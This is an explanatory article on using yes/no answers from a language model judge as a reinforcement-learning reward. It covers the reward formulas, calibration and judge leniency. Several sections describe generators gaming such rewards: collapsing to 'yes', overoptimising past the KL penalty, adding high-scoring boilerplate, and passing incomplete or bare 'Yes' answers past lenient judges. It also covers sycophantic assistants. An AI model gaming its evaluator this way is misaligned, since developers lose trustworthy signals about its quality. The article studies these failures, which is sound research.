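# Yes/no questions to a language model as a training reward, and why long training can end in nothing but "yes"

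## What a yes/no reward model is and why people use one

A yes/no reward model is a language model that scores text by answering a yes/no question about it. Developers use the score to train another language model. A "yes" gives a high reward and a "no" gives a low one, and training pushes the other model towards the kind of text that got the highest rewards. The generator is the model being trained, the judge is the model that answers questions about the generator's output, and a verdict is the judge's yes or no about one output.

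In *ZYN*, Gallego (2023) trained a small generator to write positive film reviews. The generator was a version of GPT-2 that had already learned to imitate IMDB reviews. Each review it wrote went to a judge model, Flan-T5-large, with the question "Is this movie review positive?" The reward was how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No" as the next word, so nobody had to label reviews to build it. The full experiment added a question about repetition to keep the output from degenerating. The reviews became far more positive, as measured by a separate sentiment classifier.

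### Language models, rewards and the KL penalty

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, developers run the model over a large body of text and adjust its weights so that the token that actually followed becomes more probable. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A program can also read the probabilities without generating any text. A yes/no reward model does this after a prompt that ends in a question, and bases its reward on the probability that the next token is "Yes".

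A model fresh from pretraining continues documents and isn't particularly inclined to answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a treaty on plant varieties. In instruction tuning, developers continue the same next-token training on examples of requests followed by good answers, until the model reliably answers questions. They can then use a general model as a judge, even for questions that nobody trained it on. Researchers call this use zero-shot because the model works from an instruction alone, with no training or examples for the particular task.

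Instruction tuning needs someone to supply good responses, while reinforcement learning needs only a score for each response the generator produces. The generator writes a batch of responses, a scoring function gives each one a reward, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes the tokens in higher-scoring responses more probable and those in lower-scoring responses less probable. The generator then writes a new batch, and the process repeats. The algorithm receives only the score, not the reason for it, so over thousands of rounds it can find kinds of text that score well but that nobody had in mind.

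People cannot read every output of such a loop, so developers usually train a reward model to stand in for their judgment. The standard recipe comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank competing outputs. The reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts. This kind of reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one score. If two responses score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers the one scoring *a* is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores mean 50%, a lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two means about 88%. Developers fit the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points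 to every score would change nothing. The recipe worked well enough that the contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

The reward model only approximates what people want, and training can continue past the point where the approximation holds. The measured reward then keeps rising while real quality falls, which is called overoptimisation. The usual way to limit this is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) is an early example of this approach. Human labellers picked the best of four outputs, a reward model learned from their picks, and a penalty kept the generator from moving too far from its starting point.

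For each token the generator writes, the program compares the token's current probability with its probability under the starting model. It subtracts a penalty from the reward when the generator favours text that the starting model would rarely have produced. Suppose the starting model would write a certain text once in a million tries and the generator now writes it every time. The penalty is then the natural logarithm of a million, about 13.8, multiplied by a coefficient that the developer chooses. Even if this penalty is large, it is finite, so a large enough gain in reward will outweigh it. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the generator may simply exploit the reward model's errors if there is no penalty.

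### From human raters to a single question

Language models first replaced human raters by comparing pairs of responses. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant at Anthropic without human labels for harm. They showed a judge model a conversation, two candidate responses marked (A) and (B), and one of 16 written principles, such as a request to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. The prompt ended with "The answer is:", and the researchers computed the probability the judge gave each option. They combined 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness and used them to train a preference model (another name for a reward model), which then supplied the reward. This was the start of reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, in which a model rather than a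 person supplies the reward or the preference.

Bai and colleagues found that using the judge's probabilities as training targets gave much better results than rounding them to 0 or 1. When the judge reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1 anyway, and the generator learned to give more extreme responses, so they limited the probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent. They also found that generators could be over-trained. These generators became too harsh with people who made harmful requests, or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to such requests. Both observations rest more on reading samples than on measurement, but the boilerplate looks like a mild early case of a generator settling on a phrase that scores well almost anywhere.

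In Constitutional AI, the judge's answers trained a preference model, which then supplied the generator's reward. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) removed the preference model. The prompt to GPT-3 contained a description of the task, the user's objective, an account of what the learning agent had just done, and a question asking whether that behaviour met the objective. A small program converted the answer to a reward of 0 or 1.

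One of their tests was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, neither gets anything. The researchers trained the responder to match a particular user's taste, for instance rejecting any offer below 30% of the money. Given ten labelled examples, GPT-3 did about as well as an ordinary classifier trained on the same ten. Given one example and a short explanation, GPT-3 stayed accurate but the classifier did not. Without the explanation, GPT-3's labelling accuracy fell by 32% on average and the trained agents' accuracy by 29%. In another test, on two-player games with four possible outcomes, the prompt contained no examples, only the definition of an objective such as equal rewards for both players. Across their tasks, Kwon and colleagues report that their agents were 35% more accurate on average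 than the baseline.

These results support the idea that a prompted model can stand in for a reward function, but they are weak evidence about what happens when training a language model. The responder in the Ultimatum Game could only accept or reject, and the researchers had collected GPT-3's answers to 50 proposals in advance and reused them as the reward. Unlike a language model, which can write any string of tokens, such an agent has no way to produce an input that the judge handles badly.

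By the middle of 2023, several people had arrived at yes/no reward models for text. JD-P's *MiniHF*, an open-source tool for fine-tuning language models on one's own computer or a rented one, used a judge that answered questions such as whether a text "is becoming or has become a wedding party". JD-P remarked that "a lot of people are suddenly having these same ideas" and pointed to *Tree of Thoughts*, a method for searching through a model's possible continuations, which could also use an instruction-tuned model's yes/no answer as a score. Gallego's film reviews date from the same year. The approach has since spread. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, had a judge rate outputs from 1 to 10 during training. *TOPReward* (2026) applies the approach to robots. It prompts a model that takes video as input with footage and the claim that the footage shows a completed task,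 and uses the probability of the answer "True" as the reward.

### What the method saves and what it gives up

People use yes/no reward models mainly because they need no labelled data. Lambert puts the cost of a single human preference label at a dollar or more as of 2026, and that of a label from a strong model at under a cent. Lee and colleagues estimated a smaller saving, with model labels over ten times cheaper than human ones. A yes/no reward model also saves labour and time. To add a new criterion to a conventional reward model, developers have to write new instructions for raters, collect new rankings and train the model again, whereas with a yes/no judge they edit a sentence. Gallego trained generators for reviews about boring characters, reviews about thrilling plots and professional-sounding reviews by changing only the question. In another experiment the question was "Is the AI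 against guns?", and flipping the sign of the reward was enough to train a generator with the opposite opinion.

Scoring is also quick because the judge reads the text and the question in one pass and generates no text. The program only looks up the probabilities of two tokens. The method's one technical requirement is access to those probabilities. Gallego could not get them from the commercial model gpt-3.5-turbo and had to ask it for written ratings instead.

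A yes/no reward model scores each output separately, without comparing it to another. Gallego counts this as an advantage, because two responses to the same prompt are often so close in quality that ranking them is hard. But a yes/no judge can approve every output, while a judge that must pick (A) or (B) always rejects one.

The larger loss is the human check. In the InstructGPT recipe, people looked at tens of thousands of outputs from the kind of model being trained and said which they preferred. A yes/no reward model can be used for an entire training run without anyone confirming that its "yes" means what the developer intended. For example, the question "Is this movie review positive?" does not cover whether the review is good, or even whether the text is a review. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while data from models has little noise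 but a lot of bias. Bias is the worse problem in a reward, because random errors tend to average out over many outputs, while a consistent error gives the generator the same incentive in every round.

Bai and colleagues warned that handing supervision to models means automating decisions and "quite possibly obscuring" them. Gallego asked for "careful human examination" of the judge and the resulting text whenever someone applies the method to a new task. Gallego also acknowledged that the evaluation in *ZYN* relied on automatic metrics and that people read only a subset of the samples.

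### Collapse to yes, leniency and sycophancy

JD-P warned users of MiniHF that if they trained too long, the generator would converge to saying "yes". This seems stranger than a biased score, because the judge was the model asked to answer yes or no, while the generator was asked to write, say, a story. The judge was also frozen, meaning that its weights did not change while the generator trained, so the two models could not have drifted into the habit together.

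Collapse to yes is different from leniency, though people call both agreement. In a collapse, the generator ends up writing little but "yes", and the judge approves all of it. A lenient judge tends to accept wrong outputs, and it can do so before any training starts. Leniency alone does not explain the collapse, because if a judge approved everything equally, every output would earn the same reward and the algorithm would have no reward difference to learn from. For "yes" to win, the judge has to score it above an honest attempt at the task, by enough to outweigh the KL penalty.

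Findings about chatbots that flatter their users are little help in predicting whether a frozen judge will score the bare word "yes" above a film review. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, define sycophancy as responses that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones. They found it in all five AI assistants they tested and traced part of it to human raters, who were more likely to prefer a response when it matched the user's views. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) defines factual sycophancy more narrowly, as a model endorsing a claim that it would otherwise recognise as false, because the user appears to support it. A generator that answers a request for a story with "yes" isn't endorsing anyone's claim, and training against a yes/no judge may not involve a user at all.

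## How a yes or no becomes a numerical reward

The way a program turns the judge's answer into a number partly determines whether a response of just "yes" can outscore an honest film review. Gallego gives several formulas for this conversion, all starting from the same two logits.

### From the prompt to two logits

The program puts the generator's output into a template, with the text first and the question after it. For a film review, the prompt consists of the label "Text:", the review, the question "Is this movie review positive?" and the label "Response:".

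The judge processes the whole prompt in one forward pass (a single run through the network) and produces a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. To get probabilities, the program raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between logits.

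### The formulas in ZYN

Let v_yes and v_no be the logits that the program reads off for "Yes" and "No". The simplest reward is v_yes itself. Gallego's main alternative is the probability of "Yes" when "No" is the only other option:

p = exp(v_yes) / (exp(v_yes) + exp(v_no))

A conventional reward model uses the same formula to predict which of two responses a person will prefer. Here "Yes" and "No" take the place of the two responses.

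The log-odds reward is log(p / (1 − p)), which simplifies to v_yes − v_no. Gallego proposes it to widen the range of rewards. When p rises from 0.99 to 0.999, a reward equal to p increases by only 0.009, while the log-odds reward, which has no upper limit, increases by about 2.3.

The rescaled reward is k_s(p − k_c), where k_c is the value of p at which the reward is zero and k_s sets how far apart the rewards lie. For the film reviews, Gallego used k_s = 10 and k_c = 0.5, so rewards ran from −5 to 5, with zero when the judge was evenly split between yes and no. The scale matters because the KL penalty is subtracted from the reward, so multiplying the reward by ten changes the balance between them as much as dividing the penalty's coefficient by ten. Gallego recommends choosing among the formulas separately for each task.

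Suppose the judge gives review A logits of 3 for "Yes" and 1 for "No", and gives review B logits of 5 and 6.

| Reward | Review A | Review B |
|---|---|---|
| v_yes | 3 | 5 |
| p | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| log-odds, v_yes − v_no | 2 | −1 |
| 10(p − 0.5) | 3.8 | −2.3 |

The last formula averages the rewards from several questions, with weights that add up to 1. Gallego's second question for film reviews was "Is this text too repetitive?" The program swaps the two logits for this question because "No" is the good answer. If review A gets logits of 0.5 for "Yes" and 2 for "No", the swapped p is 0.82. With equal weights, the average for the two questions is 0.85, and the rescaled reward is 3.5.

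Because the scores are averaged, a high score on one question can offset a low score on the other. If the judge is certain that a review is positive and certain that it is repetitive, the review gets 1 and 0, which average to 0.5. A review on which the judge is undecided both times gets the same average. Gallego added questions because the quirks of several prompts should be harder for a generator to exploit than those of one, an idea that rubrics take further.

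### Why the "Yes" logit alone is a poor score

Review B has the higher "Yes" logit, yet the judge would answer "No" to it. This can happen because some texts make any yes/no answer more likely. A review that ends by asking the reader a question might raise both logits, and a reward based on v_yes would go up as if the review had improved. In Gallego's preliminary training, raising the "Yes" logit also raised the "No" logit, and the generator soon collapsed. Subtracting v_no from v_yes removes whatever the two logits have in common.

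Gallego also compared two ways of scoring sentiment without training a model. XGen-7B, an instruction-tuned model, wrote 500 film reviews on request, and a search procedure kept the best one for each combination of topic and sentiment. One version of the score used only the "Yes" token for the question "Is the previous review positive?". The reviews it ranked as most negative included "I can try, give me a movie so I can review it", which isn't a review. "Yes" was probably unlikely because the question didn't apply, but without "No" for comparison, a low score could mean either that or strong disapproval. The other version contrasted "Yes" with "No" across eight questions, and the sample texts it selected were actual, scathing reviews. Because this version both added questions and included "No", the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the contrast.

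The two-way probability has a weakness too, because it ignores how likely the judge is to say either word. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.0003 and "No" has 0.0001, p is 0.75, the same as it would be with 0.75 and 0.25. In the first case the judge would almost certainly have written something else, and the reward depends on the ratio of two tiny probabilities. A program can catch such cases by also recording the sum of the two probabilities.

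### Hard verdicts, written reasoning and ratings

A program can also give a reward of 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines both this hard reward and a soft one for training on exam questions. The judge receives an expert's reference answer and the last line of the generator's response, and outputs 1 or 0. The hard reward is the sampled digit. The soft reward is the probability of 1 if the judge outputs 1, and one minus the probability of 0 if it outputs 0.

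A hard verdict carries at most one bit of information. If the program always takes the more likely answer, a review with p = 0.51 earns as much as one with p = 0.99. If it samples the answer, "yes" comes up with probability p, so the reward equals p on average but is noisy. Estimating p for review A with a standard error of one percentage point would take about 1,050 sampled verdicts, while the soft reward gives p from one forward pass.

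Hard verdicts also produce more ties. Su and colleagues standardise rewards within each batch by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If all outputs in a batch earn the same reward, they set the standardised rewards to zero, and the generator learns nothing about the task from that batch. Soft rewards avoid this because they are almost never exactly equal. But standardising stretches a batch with p between 0.991 and 0.993 to the same spread as one with p between 0.1 and 0.9, so tiny differences that may mean nothing affect training as strongly as large ones.

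A finer score helps only if higher scores correspond to better answers. In one comparison, Su and colleagues used fixed rules instead of a judge. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.4% on mathematics questions before training. It reached 57.2% after training with a reward of 1 whenever the response contained the reference answer, but fell to 41.7% after training with a graded reward for word overlap with the reference.

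Some projects use a threshold to turn soft scores back into hard ones. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) samples several yes/no answers about each requirement in a prompt and counts the requirement as met if the share of "yes" reaches a threshold. This requires generating several answers per requirement, but it works without access to probabilities. *VLAW* (2026), a robotics project, used a fine-tuned model to judge from 16 video frames whether a robot had succeeded. The model's direct answers too often counted failures as successes, so *VLAW* accepted a success only when the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8. This substantially reduced false positives, though a stricter threshold can also reject real successes.

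Asking the judge to reason in writing first takes much more compute, since each token of the explanation needs its own pass through the model. It can also make the soft score less useful. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had four judges rate responses from 1 to 9, with and without writing a brief explanation first. For GPT-4o, the explanation cut the average spread of the rating probabilities from 0.103 to 0.039, with the full range of ratings scaled to 1, because the judge had already committed to one line of argument by the time it gave its rating. Bai and colleagues had seen the same effect in Constitutional AI.

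When Wang and colleagues used the probability-weighted average rating on the RewardBench benchmark, asking the judge for an explanation lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 72.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 88.0% to 87.4% for GPT-4o. They tried only one reasoning prompt per setting and asked for short explanations, so the result may not hold for newer judges that reason at length.

A rating scale can convey more information than a yes or no, but judges don't use all of it. When Wang and colleagues used only the most likely rating and asked for no explanation, GPT-4o gave both responses the same number in 17% of RewardBench pairs, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 35%. The average rating still picked the preferred response in about 70% of these ties. Across all judges and settings, the average beat the most likely rating in 92 of 120 comparisons. If the judge gives its rating straight away, the average needs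 no more computation from the judge than a yes/no score, because the program reads nine probabilities instead of two.

No scale is clearly best. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested five ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, on 30 combinations of judge and dataset, and each range did best at least once. It too found that the average rating usually agreed with human scores better than the most likely rating did. *ALMA* (2024), a method for aligning models with few human labels, likewise replaced integer ratings from 0 to 10 with finer real-valued ones. Wang and colleagues and *JudgeMoE* measured agreement with people on fixed sets of text, which doesn't show how reliable a score remains when a generator trains against it.

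### Spelling, wording and hidden probabilities

The formulas treat the judge's "yes" as one token, but "Yes", "yes" and "YES" are usually different tokens that split the probability between them. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. GPT-3 was asked for the most populous nation in North America and gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When "U.S. of A." replaced "USA" among the options, "Canada" got the higher probability, because few people write "U.S. of A."

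Suppose a judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.40, "No" 0.30, "no" 0.20 and everything else 0.10. If only the capitalised words count, p is 0.57. Adding "no" to "No" lowers p to 0.44 and reverses the verdict. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that such reversals can't happen if the total probability on unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. Even then, a soft reward can be off, because p changes whenever unlisted strings take probability unevenly from the two answers. The simple fix is to add up the probabilities of each answer's variants before comparing the answers. Gallego's paper uses one token per answer in its formulas and leaves a wider set of answers, including "Unsure", to future work.

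Holtzman and colleagues proposed a different correction, which divides each answer's probability by its probability after a generic prompt without the question. It helped on most of their multiple-choice tests but did little for yes/no questions about a passage. On those, the largest GPT-3 went from 62.5% to 64.0% and the smallest fell from 58.5% to 53.5%, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 62.2%. These results suggest that zero-shot yes/no verdicts were of little use from these models, which had no instruction tuning. For a reward from a single question, the correction would not change how texts rank, because it would subtract the same number from every text's log-odds.

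The question's polarity, meaning whether the good answer is "yes" or "no", matters in a similar way, because a judge may answer "yes" both to "Is this review positive?" and to "Is this review negative?". In principle, a question whose good answer is "no" is just as easy to use, since swapping the logits turns p into 1 − p and reverses the sign of the log-odds. A fixed bias towards "yes" raises the score from the first question and lowers the swapped score from the second, so averaging their log-odds cancels it. The bias does damage in training when some texts trigger it more than others.

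Small changes in wording can have large effects. Liu and colleagues tried a plain, a rubric-style and a critical version of their rating prompt on 12 combinations of judge, dataset and scale. The average correlation with human scores was 0.32 for the plain version, 0.23 for the rubric-style version and 0.30 for the critical version. Yet the critical version did best in four of the 12 combinations, and in one translation test it raised a judge's correlation by 0.30. To find out whether a question works, developers have to test it on texts that people have already scored.

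The soft scores all require the model's probabilities, so they are unavailable if a commercial interface returns only text. Liu and colleagues estimated how much information is lost without probabilities by training a small program to combine the outputs of six judges. Its scores correlated at 0.26 with human scores when it received only the judges' final ratings, and at 0.38 when it received summaries of their rating probabilities. Without probabilities, a developer can sample the answer repeatedly and count how often it is "yes", but this costs more.

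### TOPReward: the probability of "True" as a robot's reward

*TOPReward* applies the basic approach to robotics by asking a judge whether a video shows a completed task. Its reward is the logarithm of the probability the judge assigns to "True". The method tracks a robot's progress by scoring longer and longer portions of the video.

The researchers chose "True" because its probability differed more between the ends of successful and failed attempts than that of other words, such as "Yes". They also tried scoring the probability of the whole task description, which worked less well. They argue that a video with an apple in it makes the word "apple" likely whether or not the robot has peeled the apple.

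The scores were tested by measuring how well their order matched the order of the frames in successful attempts, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. On 497 videos covering 113 tasks, the open model Qwen3-VL-8B reached 0.94. A rival method called GVL, which has the model write out completion percentages for shuffled frames, reached only 0.32 with the same model. Robometer-4B, a reward model trained for robotics, reached 0.86.

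A score that rose with time would also do well on this test, so the researchers paired videos with the wrong instructions. The average reward fell from −1.68 to −5.04, or from a typical probability of about 19% to about 0.6%. They also tested how well the method separated 150 successful attempts from 129 failures. For this they added the contrast that Gallego had found necessary, subtracting the log-probability of "False" from that of "True" and that of "No" from that of "Yes". With the larger Qwen3-VL-32B, a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 96.5% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Robometer-4B.

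The same judge, asked the same question, can be a good or a mediocre reward model depending on a few formatting markers around the prompt. Developers usually tune chat models on conversations with special markers at the start and end of each turn, and a chat template adds these markers to a prompt. The researchers normally left the template out. When they included it, the average ordering score on three datasets fell from 0.945 to 0.500 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.652 to 0.523 for Molmo2-8B, another open model. The interface to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returns token probabilities but requires a chat format. With that model, the method scored only 0.43 on a separate collection of 33 datasets, while written percentages scored 0.57. The researchers think the chat format may be part of the reason.

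They then used the scores to train a real robot arm. For each of six tasks, they collected 50 demonstrations and gave more weight to the steps during which the score rose. The arm did better on all six tasks than after plain imitation of the same demonstrations. On "place doll in box", it went from 7 out of 10 to 10 out of 10. But the demonstrations were fixed in advance, and the reward only determined how much each step counted. Unlike a generator trained against a yes/no judge, the arm could not try new behaviour and keep whatever raised the probability of "True".

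## How reliable the verdicts are, and whether judges lean towards yes

Researchers usually test judges on outputs collected in advance. The models that produced these outputs were not trained against the judge being tested, so the tests show how good a reward the judge provides at the start of training, when that reward is probably at its best.

### Calibration and ranking

A judge is calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often answers are correct. For example, about 70% of the answers it rates 70% likely to be correct should be correct. Calibration alone doesn't make a judge useful for training, because the judge must rank good outputs above bad ones. If half of all answers are correct and a judge gives every answer 50%, it is perfectly calibrated, but every answer earns the same reward.

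Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic tested an early form of the yes/no score, called P(True), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). After a model answered a question, the researchers showed it the question and its answer, and asked whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model assigns to (A). Most of the models had only been through pretraining, and the largest had 52 billion parameters.

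The largest model was well calibrated on answers taken from existing multiple-choice tests, half of them correct and half wrong, apart from some overconfidence near 0 and 1. It did worse on its own answers. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Twenty worked examples made it reasonably calibrated, but adding examples improved calibration more than it improved the ranking of correct answers above incorrect ones. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped on short questions. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be correct than the model's answers in general.

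Kadavath and colleagues suspected that a model judges its own mistakes to be plausible. In line with this, models of every size sorted correct from incorrect answers more easily when a smaller model had written them. A yes/no reward model is therefore likely to be less reliable when the generator is equally capable.

The researchers also ran a quick test on a model trained with human feedback, which is closer to the chat models that people use as judges today. Its probabilities were badly calibrated, but dividing all its logits by 2.5 largely fixed this on three test sets. If "True" and "False" are the only options, this divides the log-odds by 2.5, so a probability of 99% becomes 86%, but the order of the outputs stays the same. For a generator trained on the log-odds reward, the fix is equivalent to multiplying the KL penalty by 2.5.

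### Judges trained to answer yes or no

Developers who have labelled examples can train a judge on its yes/no question. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed adding the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" after a problem and a proposed solution, then training the model to answer "Yes" for correct solutions and "No" for incorrect ones. The reward is the probability of "Yes", as in the zero-shot method, but developers have to pay for labels, which the zero-shot method doesn't need.

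In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how well such verifiers handle new wording. They compared them with conventional reward models, which have an extra scoring layer, and with implicit reward models, which don't use a yes/no question. An implicit reward model scores a response by how much more likely the model is to write it after training than it was before training.

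In one experiment, researchers trained implicit reward models, conventional reward models and yes/no verifiers on prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The training taught all three to prefer agreeing responses, such as "A truthful reply is yes", to disagreeing ones, such as "My judgement: no". The researchers then tested them on paraphrases, such as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope". The implicit reward models preferred the agreeing paraphrase only about 2% of the time, while the other two types got every pair right.

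Razin and colleagues explain the difference by working out how one training step changes the score of a response the model has never seen. An implicit reward depends on the exact tokens in the response. A yes/no verifier reads the whole response before scoring it, and the score depends mainly on the hidden representation, the list of numbers the network computes from what it has read. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so a training step that raises the score of one tends to raise the scores of the others. The derivation assumes that training doesn't change these representations, but the experimental results matched the prediction without relying on that assumption.

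Reading for meaning doesn't make a judge reliable on unfamiliar material. The conventional reward models trained on general chat data picked the better response in 75.2% of held-out pairs. Their accuracy fell to 66.5% when GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated the responses, and to 62.1% on mathematics and code. The conventional models trained on mathematics got 97.1% of new mathematics pairs right but only 50.5% of pairs from chat and code, which is no better than guessing. The yes/no verifiers differed from the implicit models in the same way the conventional models did.

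### Typed decision models

By October 2026, several companies offered typed decision models, which take a text and a question with a fixed set of answers and return a probability for each answer in a single pass, instead of generating text. Most are fine-tuned language models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared eight typed decision models with seven ordinary language-model judges, five from 2026 and two from 2024. Each judge had to pick the better of two responses.

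On 439 pairs from preference datasets, the typed models were right 65% to 78% of the time and the 2026 language models 72% to 80%. On a second set of questions with definite answers, where both responses were correct but one was less clear, almost every judge scored above 90%. The typed models cost about one thirty-seventh as much as the language models. Six of the eight typed models gave the same verdict more than 99.7% of the time when they saw a preference pair again.

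On the preference pairs, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy ranged from 7 to 25 percentage points. The model with the largest gap, Solar Decide, had an average confidence of 90% and was right 67% of the time.

Lukassen and colleagues then changed details that shouldn't affect the verdict. Every typed model was biased in at least three of twelve such tests. Rewriting the better response in an emotional tone had the largest effect, cutting a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Some rewrites may also have made the response less clear, though. The typical model also marked down whichever response contained an invented citation. Its accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was in the worse response and fell to 41% when it was in the better one. The two best-calibrated models, D1 and Perplexity Decider, were about as biased as the others.

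These changes often moved the probability without reversing the verdict. In the tests of tone, citations, response order and claims about what most people prefer, there were about a fifth of prompts on which the typical model's probability moved by more than 0.10 but its verdict stayed the same. This doesn't matter to someone who reads only the verdicts. But Lukassen and colleagues point out that if the probability is a training reward, the generator's reward rises or falls for an irrelevant reason.

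All these tests compared pairs of responses, so they don't show how often a judge would accept a bad response on its own.

### Leniency

Two rates describe a judge that accepts or rejects one output at a time. The true positive rate is the share of good outputs it accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of bad outputs it rejects. A judge can have high overall accuracy despite a very poor true negative rate. If 92.5% of outputs are good, a judge that accepts everything is 92.5% accurate, with a true positive rate of 100% and a true negative rate of 0%.

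Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found that most of the judges they tested leaned towards yes. They had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and then had each model judge the feedback from all 14. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found only about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also accepted the least valid feedback, 83.8%.

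Combining the judges' votes still let most of the invalid feedback through. A majority vote rejected 19.2% of it. A minority veto, in which four "invalid" votes out of 14 were enough to reject, raised that to 30.9% and accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all 14 judges, so no voting rule could have caught it.

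A "yes" from such a judge is more likely to be correct when more of the outputs are good. The table uses an imaginary judge with a true positive rate of 0.95 and a true negative rate of 0.30, which are close to the minority veto's rates.

| Good outputs | Outputs the judge accepts | Good outputs among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 92.5% | 93.1% | 94.4% |
| 50% | 82.5% | 57.6% |
| 10% | 72.5% | 13.1% |

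In the middle row, the judge accepts 95% of the good outputs and 70% of the bad ones. Each group is half of the total, so the judge accepts 0.95 × 50% + 0.70 × 50% = 47.5% + 35% = 82.5% of all outputs. In the first row, the judge looks fine. The last row could describe a generator at the start of training on a hard task, when nearly all its outputs are wrong but the judge still approves most of them.

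Such a judge still gives the generator some useful information. With a hard reward, a good output earns 0.95 on average and a bad one 0.70. The difference of 0.25 favours the good output, but is only a quarter of what a perfect judge would give.

### A model of leniency, and judges that accept "Yes"

In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how lenient language models are as judges. They chose an easy task so that people would rarely disagree about the right verdict. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions, and 11 models, possibly including some of the same ones, served as judges. Each judge saw the question, a list of reference answers and the model's answer, and replied "correct" or "incorrect".

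Their model of a judge has two parts. With probability P_c, the judge gives the right verdict. Otherwise it ignores the answer and accepts it with probability P_+, which measures its leniency. This gives:

true positive rate = P_c + (1 − P_c) × P_+

true negative rate = P_c + (1 − P_c) × (1 − P_+)

Adding the two equations shows that P_c is the sum of the two rates minus 1. For the imaginary judge above, P_c is 0.25 and P_+ is 0.93. The next table gives the published estimates for four judges and the rates calculated from them.

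| Judge | P_c | P_+ | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 96% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.88 | 0.82 | 98% | 90% |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 99% | 88% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 99.7% | 66% |

A high P_+ means that when a judge goes wrong, it is usually by accepting a wrong answer. Such a judge can still reject most wrong answers. Llama-3 70B, for example, has a P_+ of 0.90 and rejects 88% of them. By this measure, every judge was lenient except JudgeLM-7B, a model fine-tuned for judging, with an estimate of 0.19. That estimate is hard to believe, because JudgeLM-7B gave eight of the nine models higher marks than people did.

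These judges rejected far more bad outputs than the judges in *Beyond Consensus* did, probably because these judges had reference answers. Checking "Mark Philippoussis" against a list that contains "Mark Philippoussis" is much easier than working out whether a comment on a student's program is right. Many yes/no reward models have no reference answer, since nobody can write one for a question like "Is this movie review positive?"

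A judge's mistakes also depend on the answer it is judging. Thakur and colleagues sorted one model's wrong answers by type. When an answer named the wrong person or thing, GPT-4 Turbo caught 98.3% of the errors and Llama-3 70B caught 96.6%. When the answer was merely incomplete, such as "Edward" for "Edward VI", they caught 33.9% and 23.3%. A generator could therefore get more wrong answers past these judges by giving incomplete ones.

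Thakur and colleagues also replaced every answer with "Yes" and, in another test, with "Sure", both of which are wrong for every question in the set. Some judges still accepted a significant number of these answers, notably Llama-2 70B, which agreed with people fairly well on real answers. The judges made fewer mistakes when the answer was a copy of the question. The researchers suggest that when an answer has no connection to the question, a judge may fail to identify what to evaluate and instead check one of the reference answers, which is correct.

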